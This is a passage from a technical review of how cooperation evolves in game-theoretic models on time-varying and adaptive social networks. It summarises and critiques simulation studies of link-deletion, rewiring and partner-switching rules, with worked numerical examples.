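Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, simulated the game on recorded contacts among 100 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over six months, divided into five-minute snapshots, and among 78 attendees of a four-day conference, divided into two-minute snapshots. Players kept their strategies for a fixed interval while the network ran through its snapshots, then updated them by the Fermi rule with β = 1, using their total payoffs from that interval. Short intervals favoured defectors. In the university data, cooperation rose as the interval lengthened to two months, after which it was practically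 the same as on a single network of all the recorded contacts. Cardillo and colleagues concluded that changing ties favour selfish behaviour.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, found that changing networks generally help cooperation. They used records of contacts among 113 conference attendees, 180 and 327 students at a French high school in two different years, and 92 office workers (sample sizes from the 2016 preprint of the same title by Li, Zhou and colleagues). They combined the contacts into snapshots of 1 to 24 hours, and players played the weak prisoner's dilemma, with proportional imitation, for g rounds on each snapshot. For a broad range of g and almost every value of T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, more players cooperated than on the fixed network of all contacts.

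The exception was small g, where the network changed before patterns of cooperation could settle. Li, Zhou and colleagues attributed the earlier result to this, since Cardillo and colleagues allowed only one game per snapshot and updated strategies comparatively infrequently. So the two studies differ mainly in how much people copy each other before changing partners.

The gain also depends on the benchmark, a network that pools days of contacts and so gives each player far more partners than any one snapshot does. Sparse networks help cooperation even when they never change, so part of the gain may come from sparseness rather than change. In artificial networks of 1,000 players, where each snapshot activated a random fraction of the links, the gain did shrink as that fraction rose. This makes it hard to accept Li, Zhou and colleagues' claim that change alone is enough to improve cooperation.

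They also proposed a measure of how much a network changes. For each pair of successive snapshots, it divides the number of links that appear or disappear by the number present in at least one of the two, and then averages over the sequence. If a snapshot has ten links and the next keeps five and adds five new ones, the value is 10/15, or 0.67. A fixed network scores 0, and one that replaces every link each time scores 1. Cooperation was highest at intermediate values. Clusters cannot form when the network changes too much, and the snapshots that changed slowly were also dense, which helps defectors.

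### Does it matter that people meet in bursts?

Human contact is bursty, with spells of intense activity separated by long gaps. Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the bursts by shuffling the times and participants of the recorded contacts, and cooperation rose in all four datasets. Cardillo and colleagues also found more cooperation when they shuffled the order of their network snapshots. Bursts make it harder for cooperators to form stable clusters because different people are active at different times.

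This need not contradict the 20% reduction in (b/c)* that Su and colleagues found with uneven timing, because the bursts are of different kinds. In their model, the whole network changes quickly in some periods and slowly in others, so all players share the slow periods, whereas in the contact records each individual has their own bursts.

In *Promoting collective cooperation through temporal interactions*, Meng, McAvoy and Li (2025) found that bursts of contact made little difference on random networks where every player has the same degree. When they generated contacts with highly uneven gaps between them, the critical ratio stayed close to that degree. On scale-free networks, the ratio varied from one bursty sequence to another, which their theory explains.

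### The order in which people meet

In the model of Meng and colleagues, players can copy anyone they interact with at any point in the recording, so the network of who can copy whom stays fixed and only the network of who plays whom changes. Each player's payoff is averaged over their current partners, and strategies update by the death-birth rule under weak selection.

For each snapshot, q is the total reproductive value of the players who have at least one game, and ℓ measures how likely players are to copy the people they are currently playing with. Meng and colleagues call the ratio H = q/ℓ "hub priority", because it rises when well-connected players are more involved. If the same set of games is repeated indefinitely and tracing two strategies back to a common source takes many steps, their approximation for (b/c)* is close to H.

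If everyone has k links and all the links are active, q = 1 and ℓ = 1/k, so H = k, the usual threshold. If only some of the links are active, q and ℓ shrink in the same proportion, so H is still k. On these networks it therefore makes no difference who plays when, even if interactions come in bursts. On networks where people have different numbers of links, H varies between snapshots, so the order of the snapshots matters too.

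Early snapshots matter most because the process starts with a lone cooperator and its outcome is more likely to be settled as time passes. Meng and colleagues therefore sorted the snapshots from lowest to highest H, which puts the games of well-connected players last. They tested this on contact records from an office, a high school, an exhibition and a hospital, with each snapshot lasting one round of updating. Sorting lowered (b/c)* compared with both the original order and 100 random orders. In the hospital data, the original order gave a negative critical ratio, and sorting made it positive.

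They also tested artificial scale-free networks of 100 to 150 players whose critical ratio was negative when all the links were permanent. Activating the links one at a time, in the sorted order, made the ratio positive in every case and brought it close to the average degree.

Meng and colleagues suggest that offices could schedule meetings in this way. But the benefit depends on cooperation first appearing at the start of the sequence. If cooperation appeared halfway through, the well-connected players' games would come early in its spread, when they do the most harm. The model also assumes that people can copy those they have not yet met, as long as the two meet at some point in the recording.

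Networks can also change by growing, as new players join an existing population in sequence. Sheng, Li and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics on sequential temporal networks*, derived conditions under which such growth helps cooperation, sometimes even where selection would oppose it on the fixed network. Cooperators can take over the population while it is small, then spread step by step as it grows, while their cluster resists newly arrived defectors.

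### Uneven networks and the time to take over

On fixed networks, a lone cooperator needs a higher b/c to succeed when some players have many more links than others. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, found that this effect can reverse when links come and go. They simulated 200 players on scale-free networks and on random networks where every player has the same degree, both with an average degree of 6. In each snapshot, a random fraction p of the links was active for g updates, with one player updating at a time. They estimated the chance of a takeover from 400,000 runs per setting, with δ = 0.01.

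At p = 0.3, when players had 1.8 links on average, the threshold for cooperation was lower on scale-free networks than on equal-degree networks at every g tested. At p = 0.7, when players had 4.2 links on average, the equal-degree networks had the lower threshold, as they do when links are permanent.

The time a strategy needs to take over the network explains this. Hubs spread a strategy quickly, so copying gets further on a scale-free snapshot before the links change. When snapshots are sparse, this speed outweighs a slightly lower chance of eventually taking over. In denser snapshots, the difference in speed shrinks and the difference in the chance of takeover grows. Longer snapshots also reduce the advantage of scale-free networks, because copying then has time to run its course on either kind of network.

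Li, Meng and colleagues found the same reversal in contact records from a conference, a hospital, a school and an office. They compared each snapshot with an artificial one that had the same number of links, spread as evenly as possible. When each snapshot covered 30 minutes or 2 hours, depending on the dataset, cooperators took over more often on the real networks. When it covered 6 or 12 hours, they did better on the artificial ones. Uneven networks also had an advantage in a model where some players' links move to random new partners after every g updates, but it faded as g increased.

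Keeping each network in place for longer lowered the threshold for cooperation in these simulations but raised it in the star example of Su and colleagues. When random subsets of links are active, each change interrupts the growth of clusters, so cooperators benefit from slower change. When a star and a complete community trade places, each change frees cooperators from a dense community before defectors can exploit them for long.

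Switching between different kinds of network is not enough to produce that benefit. Li, Meng and colleagues also alternated between scale-free and equal-degree networks, and cooperators took over less often than when all the snapshots came from either kind alone. They attribute this to successive networks being less similar, because similarity had helped clusters to survive. In Su and colleagues' example, each jump changes the density of links but keeps the members of each community together.

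## Links cut when a player copies a new strategy

In the two 2009 models of Szolnoki and Perc, the network changes when a player copies another's strategy, whereas the networks of Su and colleagues change regardless of copying. The rules for cutting and adding links are the same for cooperators and defectors. Cooperation can still take over the whole population when a defector gets twice as much from a cooperating partner as a cooperator does, but only if players gain new links slowly enough.

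### The rule

In the main simulations, 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, start on a random network with an average of four links each. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma (R = 1, P = S = 0) and copy by proportional imitation. Three processes change the links:

- A player who copies a new strategy loses every link except the one to the player it copied. If a former partner then has no links left, the simulation gives that partner one random link.
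- Every τ rounds, each player forms a link with a random player it has no link to.
- A player who reaches 500 links dies. A newborn with the same strategy takes its place and keeps one of its links, chosen at random.

Szolnoki and Perc compare the deletions to people losing old friends when they change their lifestyle, moral values or politics. Perc and Szolnoki add the example of a new job, after which ties to former coworkers fade. In a biological reading, the copier is an animal that dies, and the winner's offspring replaces it next to the parent. The cap of 500 links represents death from old age, since players collect links over time.

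Each addition creates one link per player, and each link has two ends, so players gain two links on average. Szolnoki and Perc set the cap of 500 links high so that it would not affect the outcome, but with τ = 1, a player who loses no links reaches it in about 250 rounds.

### One adoption, step by step

In the two triangles from the first section, players 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, players 4, 5 and 6 defect, and one link joins players 3 and 4. With T = 1.5, player 3 earns 2 and player 4 earns 1.5. If the simulation compares them, player 4 copies player 3 with probability (2 − 1.5)/(1.5 × 3) ≈ 0.11. If it does, it loses its links to players 5 and 6.

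| Player | Payoff before | Payoff after, on a fixed network | Payoff after, with links deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 (now cooperates) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

On a fixed network, players 5 and 6 would exploit the new cooperator, earn more than it does and perhaps lead it to defect again. With the links deleted, they are connected only to each other and earn nothing.

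On a fixed network, a player who switches strategy turns all its links to neighbors with its old strategy into C-D links. Under the deletion rule, an adoption removes all the copier's C-D links and creates no new ones. Until the next link-addition step, new C-D links can come only from the random links that the simulation gives to players left without any.

The deletions also limit how far a defector can spread. Suppose one player defects in a network of cooperators who each have four links, and its partners have no links to one another. With T = 1.5, it earns 6 and each partner earns 3, so a partner copies it with probability 0.5. On a fixed network, this convert would exploit its three other partners and earn 4.5, and some of them would copy it. With the deletions, it loses those partners and earns 0. The original defector also earns 1.5 less for each convert. After two conversions it earns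 3, the same as the cooperators it still meets, and the spread stops until new links form.

A single cooperator among defectors can't spread in this model because it earns 0, and nobody copies a player who earns 0. The simulations start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so they show that cooperation can win from an even start but not that it can emerge when cooperators are rare.

### Groups against groups

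Once the network has split into groups that each play one strategy, copying nearly stops. Cooperators still earn a payoff of 1 from each partner, while defectors have no cooperating partners to exploit.

New links then reconnect the groups. Suppose that a share x of the population cooperates and that a cooperator has m partners in its group. With two new links per player, the cooperator earns m + 2x on average and a defector earns 2xT, so cooperators are ahead when

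m > 2x(T − 1).

With T = 1.5 and an even split, this requires only m > 0.5. For any T up to 2, three partners are enough, whatever x is. Cooperators therefore usually win the contests that follow. Each defector they convert loses its links to other defectors, and the network splits into groups again.

A cooperator can still lose an individual contest to a defector. In the triangle example, suppose the next new link connects player 6 to player 3, who has three cooperating partners. Player 3 earns 3 and player 6 earns 1.5, so only player 6 can switch. If the new link connects player 6 to player 4 instead, player 4 earns only 1, from its single cooperating partner, and may return to defection. Recent converts at the edge of a cooperating cluster can therefore be vulnerable, so Perc and Szolnoki's claim that defectors cannot invade such a cluster is too strong in their case.

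Szolnoki and Perc call this process multilevel selection. Defectors earn more than cooperators within a mixed group, but groups of cooperators earn more than groups of defectors and gradually absorb them. Biologists disagree about whether such processes are distinct from kin selection, in which helping evolves because it tends to benefit relatives. *Group selection and kin selection* replies to a multilevel model that Szolnoki and Perc cite as similar to theirs, and derives all its results from kin selection theory. For Szolnoki and Perc's model too, it may be enough to say that the deletions create strong assortment, which benefits cooperators. Groups in their model don't reproduce as units, since players change strategy one at a time.

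The main evidence for the mechanism is how the share of cooperators changes over time. At T = 1.5, with τ at 100 or more, it rises in steep jumps separated by plateaus. The plateaus last roughly τ rounds, as expected if copying has to wait for new links, and they are practically absent at τ = 30. The evidence is indirect because Szolnoki and Perc plotted the share of cooperators and did not measure the make-up of the groups.

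They also ruled out an explanation based on hubs, the very well-connected players who help cooperation on some fixed networks. Link additions and deletions roughly balance, so the distribution of links stays close to that of the original random network, with few hubs. At τ = 70, the distribution has this shape whether cooperators take over (T = 1.6) or defectors do (T = 2.7). But their companion paper, *Resolving social dilemmas on evolving random networks*, reports that adding links slowly allows highly influential hubs to emerge and that cooperators flourish around them.

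### How often new links should arrive

Szolnoki and Perc ran each setting of the weak prisoner's dilemma 1,000 times. Every run ended with all players using the same strategy, after 200 to 50,000 rounds. Cooperators won every run up to T = 1.1 with τ = 1, up to T = 1.6 with τ = 10, and up to T = 2.2 with τ = 70, which is above the game's usual upper limit of T = 2.

When links are added often, new C-D links form before copying can sort the players into groups, and the network approaches the well-mixed limit. Cooperation at τ = 1 is therefore no more common than on a fixed random network.

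Beyond τ = 70, the highest temptation that cooperators can withstand falls slightly and then levels off above 2. Szolnoki and Perc suggest that long waits between link additions give defectors more time to take over groups. They can do this only in groups that still contain both strategies, because players in a uniform group have nothing new to copy.

The weak prisoner's dilemma is also an easy test for cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc varied S as well as T in the companion paper. With τ = 1, cooperation survived up to T = 1.1 only at S = 0, and defectors took over completely once S fell below −0.037. With τ = 500, defectors won only if T was high and S was below −0.6.

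Dividing the donation game's payoffs by b − c gives R = 1, T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so these results can be stated in terms of b/c. The limit of S = −0.037 corresponds to b/c = 28, which means that with τ = 1, a cooperator's help must be worth at least 28 times its cost for any cooperation to survive. With τ = 500, cooperators take over whenever b/c exceeds about 2.7. The rule for fixed networks requires b/c > 4 when each player has four partners, although it assumes weak selection and death-birth updating.

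### Cycles in the snowdrift game

In the snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, so a cooperator who meets a defector still does better than a defector who meets another defector. Szolnoki and Perc set T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r and raised r from 0 to 1, which makes cooperation harder. With τ = 1, everyone cooperated up to r ≈ 0.41. Between r = 0.50 and r = 0.732, the share of cooperators rose and fell in regular cycles, which grew larger as r increased. At r = 0.732, runs that began with 60% cooperators settled at a steady level, while those that began with 20% went into cycles.

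In the snowdrift game with τ = 1, the cap on links drives these cycles. Cooperators form clusters around players with many links. When those players reach 500 links they die, their clusters fall apart, and defectors spread until new well-connected players emerge. The share of players with fewer than about 170 links rises and falls at the same frequency as cooperation. So at some stages many players have far more than the four links they began with, and the network no longer resembles the original one. With τ = 500, players gain links too slowly to reach the cap soon, the cycles disappear, and cooperators take over for every r.

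### How far the rule is independent of strategy

The instructions in the simulation treat all links alike, but which links disappear depends on who copies whom:

| Adoption | Links the copier loses | Copier's payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A defector copies a cooperator | D-D links and all other C-D links | 1 |
| A cooperator copies a defector | C-C links and all other C-D links | 0 |

C-D links disappear whether a player switches to cooperation or to defection. D-D links disappear only when a defector becomes a cooperator, and C-C links only when a cooperator becomes a defector. A new cooperator starts out with a partner who cooperates, while a new defector starts out with another defector, whom it cannot exploit.

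Payoffs also matter, because they determine who switches strategy and when. Perc and Szolnoki note this but still put rules triggered by copying in a separate class. Payoffs affect the deletion rule only indirectly, since the copier loses the same links however much it earned.

### Rewarding successful players with new links

In *Making new connections towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2008) also changed links when one player copied another's strategy, but they changed the links of the player being copied. That player gains a link to a random player among its partners' partners, and nobody ever loses a link. Everyone starts with four partners on a square grid, and players stop gaining links once any one of them reaches a set maximum.

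Without the rule, cooperation died out at T = 1.115. With the rule and a maximum of 50 links, about 66% of players cooperated at T = 1.24. During the first 100 rounds, cooperation fell slightly faster with the rule than without it, as defectors gained new partners to exploit, but it then recovered.

Cooperation recovers because successful cooperators still earn a payoff after their partners copy them, while successful defectors do not. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 50 partners, all of whom copy them. The cooperator earns 50, while the defector earns nothing, though it could have earned 50T from 50 cooperators. A nearby cooperator can then take over the defector's position and all its links. The final network is very unequal, and the number of players with a given number of links falls roughly exponentially as that number grows.

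Cooperation was highest when players could have at most 50 to 70 links. A maximum of 200 gave only a modest advantage, although links were distributed unequally there too, so inequality alone is not enough for high cooperation. When the maximum is very high, a few players have huge neighbourhoods that do not overlap, so strong cooperators cannot reach weakened defectors. To check this, Szolnoki and colleagues varied the maximum and counted how often the most influential players copied one another. The count rose and fell with the level of cooperation.

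Once growth stops, the network stays fixed, so this rule builds a network on which cooperators do well, whereas the deletion rule keeps operating until one strategy has taken over. Timing also matters less than under the deletion rule, since cooperation was about the same as long as successful players' chance of gaining a link was above roughly 0.2. The rule applies to both strategies, but Perc and Szolnoki acknowledge that it resembles rules based on strategy, because a strategy's performance determines who gains links.

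Perc and Szolnoki also review two of their own studies in which success changes a player's influence rather than its links. Each time a player passes on its strategy, others become more likely to copy that player in future. Cooperation increased, and again it rose most with an intermediate reward. It rose more when only players who spread defection gained influence than when only players who spread cooperation did. More players gained influence when spreading defection was rewarded, which created a sharper divide between influential and ordinary players.

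### When newcomers inherit a role model's links

In the model from *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011), a newcomer joins the population at each step and a random existing player leaves. The newcomer picks a role model from the whole population, with probability proportional to (1 + δ)^payoff, and copies its strategy, apart from rare mutations. It links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's partners with probability q.

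This resembles the biological interpretation of the deletion rule, in which a newborn appears beside its parent. But under the deletion rule the newborn is linked only to its parent, while here it can inherit most of its parent's partners.

Cavaliere and colleagues simulated 100 players in the donation game with b/c = 3, p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and δ = 0.01. Cooperators dominated most of the time, and the network was dense when they did. Defectors occasionally took over, and the network fell apart only after that. A new group of cooperators then rebuilt it, and the number of links rose with the number of cooperators.

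The same linking rule produces different networks because payoffs differ. When everyone defects, all payoffs are zero, so newcomers choose role models at random. A newcomer whose role model has k links gets p + qk links on average, which is more than k if k is below p/(1 − q) and less if k is above it. The average therefore stays near 0.6/0.15 = 4, or 3.7 by the exact formula. When everyone cooperates, well-connected players earn more, so newcomers choose them more often and the network becomes denser.

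For weak selection, Cavaliere and colleagues derived when cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run. Let G be the probability that two linked players have the same strategy, and G′ the probability that one of them has the same strategy as a randomly chosen third player. Both are calculated for a population in which payoffs have no influence. The critical ratio is

(b/c)* = (1 − G′)/(G − G′).

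The denominator measures assortment. Links tend to join players whose strategies go back to a recent common role model, because a link between two lines of descent has to survive a chance of 1 − q of being lost each time a newcomer copies one of them. For a large population with rare mutation, the result is

(b/c)* = (3 + 3ν + ν²)/(2ν + ν²), where ν = N(1 − q).

The probability p drops out because it changes the chance of every kind of link by the same factor. With 100 players and p = 0.6, the formulas give:

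| Chance of inheriting each link, q | (b/c)* | Average links per player if payoffs have no influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.07 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 29.8 |

These thresholds are far below the threshold on a fixed network with death-birth updating, which is roughly the average number of links per player. Players here interact with their partners but compete with the whole population for newcomers, so helping a partner does not particularly strengthen a rival.

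The weak-selection formula does not predict the instability in the simulations. At q = 0.85, b/c = 3 is well above the threshold of 1.07, yet defectors occasionally take over. Payoffs add up over many links in a dense network, so even a small δ produces strong selection.

This creates a trade-off between stability and prosperity. Cavaliere and colleagues measured prosperity as the population's total payoff relative to that of fully connected cooperators. At q = 0.6, takeovers were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.3 or q = 0.75, but cooperators lived in small, separate groups and earned little. Prosperity peaked at a higher q, close to where takeovers were most frequent. At still higher q, the network resembled a well-mixed population and defectors dominated.

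To study how collapse begins, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, added one defector to a population of cooperators 20,000 times for each value of q. Cooperation almost always survived over a wide range of q but failed abruptly above a threshold, which was lower under stronger selection. Recovery was much harder. A single cooperator was more likely to take over a population of defectors at low q, but it was never certain to succeed.

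They also looked for warning signs. As q approached the threshold, the population took longer to eliminate a defector, and more players defected before it recovered. Of the indicators, the average number of links changed most consistently with q, but it was a poor early warning under weak selection. All the indicators worked better under strong selection.

These models assume that newcomers meet other players only through their role model. *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks* (Akçay, 2018) also let newcomers link to random strangers. Newcomers always linked to their role model, and cooperators divided a fixed total benefit among their partners. Cooperation survived only when random links were rare. The chance of inheriting links made little difference unless it was very high, because inheriting more links makes the whole network denser without increasing assortment.

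Akçay then let the linking probabilities evolve. In a cooperative population almost any new partner is valuable, so players who formed more random links received higher payoffs and left more offspring. Random links spread until assortment was too weak to support cooperation, and cooperation collapsed. A cost for each link could prevent this, but not in the donation game, where a cooperator gives every partner the full benefit b. If cooperation is worthwhile there despite the cost of links, another link to a cooperator is also worthwhile, so random links keep increasing.

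## Links cut because the partner defects

People also drop partners for letting them down. Rules built on this idea seem sure to help cooperators when they let them leave anyone who exploits them. Cooperation also spread in one of the earliest models of this kind, where only defectors could leave.

### Defectors leaving defectors

Zimmermann, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Co-evolution of dynamical states and interactions in dynamic networks*, simulated 10,000 players with an average of eight links each, 60% of them cooperators at the start. They play the weak prisoner's dilemma, and everyone updates at once. Each round has three steps:

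- Each player adds up its payoffs from all its partners.
- Each player copies the partner who earned the most, or keeps its own strategy if no partner earned more.
- A player who has just copied a defector replaces its link to that defector, with probability p, by a link to a random player.

Only links between two defectors can break under this rule. Two defectors earn nothing from each other, so both gain by looking elsewhere. When a cooperator is linked to a defector, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The model assumes that these wishes cancel out, so the link remains. A cooperator can therefore escape a defector only by copying its strategy, which turns the link into one that can break.

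*Cooperation and emergence of role differentiation in the dynamics of social networks* (Eguíluz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2007) gives an example of how cutting links because the partner defects can hurt cooperators. Player f is the only defector, and T = 1.3.

| Player | Partners | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a | c, f | 1 |
| b | d, e, f | 2 |
| c | a, d, e | 3 |
| d | b, c | 2 |
| e | b, c | 2 |
| f (defects) | a, b | 2.6 |

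Player b copies its richest partner, f, and starts to defect. If b kept its link to f, it would earn 2.6 in the next round, less than c's 3, so a, d and e would go on copying c and defection would spread no further. If b instead replaces that link with one to player a, it has three cooperators to exploit and earns 3.9. Players a, d and e then copy b, and c, left with only defecting partners, starts to defect a round later.

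### Why cooperation spreads anyway

In large populations the outcome is usually the opposite. As under the rule that rewards copied players with new links, cooperators still earn a payoff from partners who have copied them, while defectors do not. Under this rule, a partner who has copied a defector may also cut the link, but two cooperators never cut theirs.

Cooperators gain partners from the defectors who leave other defectors. Each of these defectors links to a random player, and some reach a cooperator who earns more than any of their other partners. They copy that cooperator and keep the link. A cooperator who already has many cooperating partners is the most likely to convert new partners this way, so its lead grows.

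Eguíluz and colleagues found that on a fixed network the share of cooperators fell as T rose and approached zero at about T = 1.75. With rewiring, it stayed above 90% for T between 1 and 2, even when p was only 0.01.

These averages leave out the runs in which everyone ended up defecting. Links keep moving in that state, but there are no cooperators left to copy. At T = 1.6 and p = 0.01, 6% of runs with 10,000 players ended this way, compared with 80% of runs with 1,000 players. Average cooperation over all runs with the smaller population therefore could not have exceeded 20%. Starting with fewer cooperators also made this outcome more likely.

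The effective payoff matrix for very fast rewiring would not predict this success. C-D links last as long as C-C links here, so exploiting a cooperator still yields a higher payoff than cooperating with one. Cooperation depends instead on links and strategies changing together, which lets well-connected cooperators gain neighbors who imitate them.

### A network that depends on its hubs

The simulations usually settle into a state where nothing changes any more. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that in such a state, no two defectors are linked, and every cooperator with a defecting partner also has a cooperating partner who earns more than that defector.

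If T = 1.75, a defector with four cooperating partners earns 7. Each of those partners must earn less than 7, or the defector would copy the one that earns the most. Each must also have a partner with at least eight cooperating partners of its own, or it would copy the defector. The highest earner in the population is therefore always a cooperator.

Most cooperators are much poorer. Eguíluz and colleagues found that defectors earned more on average than cooperators, although the reverse was true on a fixed network. Payoffs were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) up to twice that of a random network. As T rose, the network had fewer hubs, each with a larger payoff.

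Cooperation is therefore vulnerable to a change in a single hub. In a run at T = 1.7 with p = 1, Zimmermann and colleagues forced the highest-earning cooperator to defect. Its followers copied it, defection spread through the network, and the share of cooperators swung widely before the population settled into a new cooperative state. Similar crises occurred without interference before the population stabilized, when a new link connected a cooperator to a richer defector. In *Cooperation, social networks, and the emergence of leadership in a prisoner's dilemma*, Zimmermann and Eguiluz (2005) found that noise could produce repeated swings between nearly full defection and full cooperation.

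The copying rule makes these swings sharper. Everyone always copies the partner with the highest payoff, so a high-scoring defector simultaneously converts all the neighbours who have no higher-scoring partner. Eguíluz and colleagues expected that letting cooperators leave defectors would increase cooperation and limit the crises.

### When any player can leave a defector

Santos and colleagues gave cooperators and defectors the same right to leave. A player is satisfied with a link if the partner cooperates and dissatisfied if the partner defects, whatever its own strategy. When the simulation considers a link, one of three things happens:

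| Link | Who wants to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C-C | Neither player | The link stays |
| C-D | The cooperator | With probability p, the cooperator moves the link to another partner of the defector. Otherwise the link stays |
| D-D | Both players | One of them keeps the link, with probability p for each, and moves it to another partner of the other player |

The probability p comes from the Fermi rule, now applied to links, so the player with the higher payoff is more likely to decide what happens to the link. A player with only one link cannot lose it, so nobody ends up without partners.

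The new partner is always a neighbour of the old one. Santos and colleagues argue that people with limited information tend to meet others through those they already know. They add that a cooperator who leaves a defector has a good chance of finding another cooperator among the defector's neighbours, because the defector has been trying to link to cooperators too.

Moving to one of the defector's other partners helps a cooperator only if at least one of those partners cooperates. In the two triangles from the first section, player 3 cooperates and wants to leave player 4, but player 4's other partners, 5 and 6, both defect, so player 3 would still be linked to a defector after moving to either one. A lone cooperator in a population of defectors has the same problem, and rewiring cannot help it until another player copies its strategy.

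New partners cannot refuse a link. Eguíluz and colleagues also assume this, arguing that maintaining a link takes nothing from a player's payoff, so an extra link can never lower it. That holds in their game, where S = 0. In the main game of Santos and colleagues, S = −1, so a cooperator loses a point for every defector who links to it, yet it cannot refuse those links.

### Cooperation when benefits are only twice the costs

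Santos and colleagues started each simulation with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, and gave every player 30 links. The hardest game had T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, which is a donation game with b/c = 2. They ran each setting 100 times with β = 0.005. Without rewiring (W = 0), the results matched those for a well-mixed population. As W rose, cooperation survived in harder games, and above about W = 4 cooperators took over even in the hardest game.

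The rule for fixed networks would require b/c > 30 here, but it concerns the chances of a single cooperator, and these simulations started with 500 cooperators. The runs at W = 0 are a better comparison because they differed only in the speed of rewiring.

W = 4 is an average for the whole population. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that people would differ in how quickly they react to a bad partner, and later models include this variation.

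### How much payoffs matter

A cooperator's chance of leaving depends on two things: whether the partner defects, and how their payoffs compare. With β = 0.005, payoffs make only a modest difference. Take the worst case among players with 30 links, a cooperator whose partners all defect (payoff −30) trying to leave a defector whose partners all cooperate (payoff 60). The cooperator succeeds with probability

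1 / (1 + exp(0.005 × 90)) ≈ 0.39.

At the start of the simulation, when about half of everyone's partners cooperate, a typical cooperator earns 0 and a typical defector earns 30. The probability is then 0.46, compared with 0.5 if payoffs had no influence. The partner's strategy, however, determines whether the link can move at all, and links between two cooperators never move.

Santos and colleagues also varied the influence of payoffs on links separately from their influence on copying. They fixed W at 2 and raised T while lowering S, so that b/c fell. Cooperators took over below a threshold value of T, and defectors took over above it. The threshold was higher when payoffs had less effect on who controlled a link. The contest over links therefore hinders cooperators on the whole, and rewiring helps them because players are dissatisfied with defectors.

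Moreira, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *Evolving the Asymmetry of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game in Adaptive Social Structures*, tested the same rule under much stronger selection (β = 1). Cooperators still took over if rewiring was fast enough. In their game, two partners' contributions are multiplied by a factor F and split equally, which is equivalent to a donation game with b/c = F/(2 − F). They tested the threshold W at F = 1.8, or b/c = 9, which makes cooperation much easier than in the game with b/c = 2.

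With F = 1.8 and β = 1, a typical cooperator at the start earns 10.5 and a typical defector 13.5, so the cooperator wins only about 5% of contests. Links between defectors always move when the simulation picks them, so they make up about 91% of the links that move at first, compared with about 52% in the main game of Santos and colleagues. The stronger the influence of payoffs, the more closely the rule resembles that of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which only defectors leave.

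Moreira and colleagues also considered cooperators who divide a fixed total contribution among all their partners. This made cooperation easier to achieve, because a hub no longer contributes more when it has more partners, and each defector linked to it gains very little. If F = 1.8 and all the partners of a cooperator with 100 links defect, the cooperator loses 10 points when it contributes 1 to each game but only 0.1 when it divides a contribution of 1 among them. Such a player still counts as a cooperator in the model, however little each partner receives.

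### Why more links require faster rewiring

Santos and colleagues ran the game with 10, 20, 30 and 40 links per player, and the threshold W rose each time. They explain this by the larger number of links to rewire. But defectors also gain a bigger lead in payoff when everyone has more partners. The following estimates are for the start of a simulation, when half the players cooperate and strategies are randomly placed:

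| Links per player | A typical defector's lead in payoff | Net loss of cooperators per round of copying | Rounds needed to consider every link once at W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 19 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

With more links, cooperators thus lose ground faster and take longer to change partners. The same reasoning explains why Santos and colleagues found a lower threshold when selection was weaker, since a smaller β slows the loss of cooperators and leaves more time for rewiring.

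### Why hubs are largest at the threshold

Everyone starts with the same number of links, but rewiring makes some players much better connected than others. Santos and colleagues found that the largest number of links held by any player at the end of a run peaked near the threshold W.

When W is well below the threshold, cooperators die out before they can attract many links. Near the threshold, a few cooperators survive, and links concentrate on them because everyone wants them as partners. Above it, cooperators remain common, and the rewired links are spread over many of them.

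These hubs help cooperators recover, but an unequal network is not enough when the average number of links is high. Santos and colleagues concluded that cooperation in such populations also needs the links to keep changing.

Once defectors have died out, nobody is dissatisfied, so the network stops changing. The final pattern of links therefore reflects the competition that led to cooperation. Santos and colleagues suggest that such a process could explain the unequal numbers of links in real social networks. Their model produces a similar range of patterns, but this is weak evidence because other processes can also make networks unequal.

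### Leaving a defector for a stranger

In 2009, Fu, Wu and Wang introduced partner switching, a rule that lets cooperators leave defectors without competing over the link. Lee, Malik and Mucha (2018), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, studied it with 1,000 players who had an average of ten links. Each step picks a random link between a cooperator and a defector (a C-D link). With probability w, one of the two players copies the other by the Fermi rule. Otherwise, the cooperator drops the defector and links to a random player. The process ends when no C-D links remain, which leaves cooperators and defectors in separate groups.

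The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0, T = 1 + u and P = u, which is a donation game with b/c = 1/u plus a bonus of u for every encounter. Payoffs strongly affect who is copied because Lee and colleagues set the selection strength at 30. With a lead of only 0.2 points, the player with the higher payoff has a 99.8% chance of being the one copied.

When half the players cooperated at first, cooperators died out if w was above about 0.4 at u = 0.2, or above about 0.1 at u = 0.8. Here W equals (1 − w)/w, so cooperators needed about 1.5 link changes per strategy update to survive when b/c = 5 (u = 0.2), and about 9 when b/c = 1.25 (u = 0.8). As in the model of Santos and colleagues, cooperation needs faster rewiring when b/c is lower.

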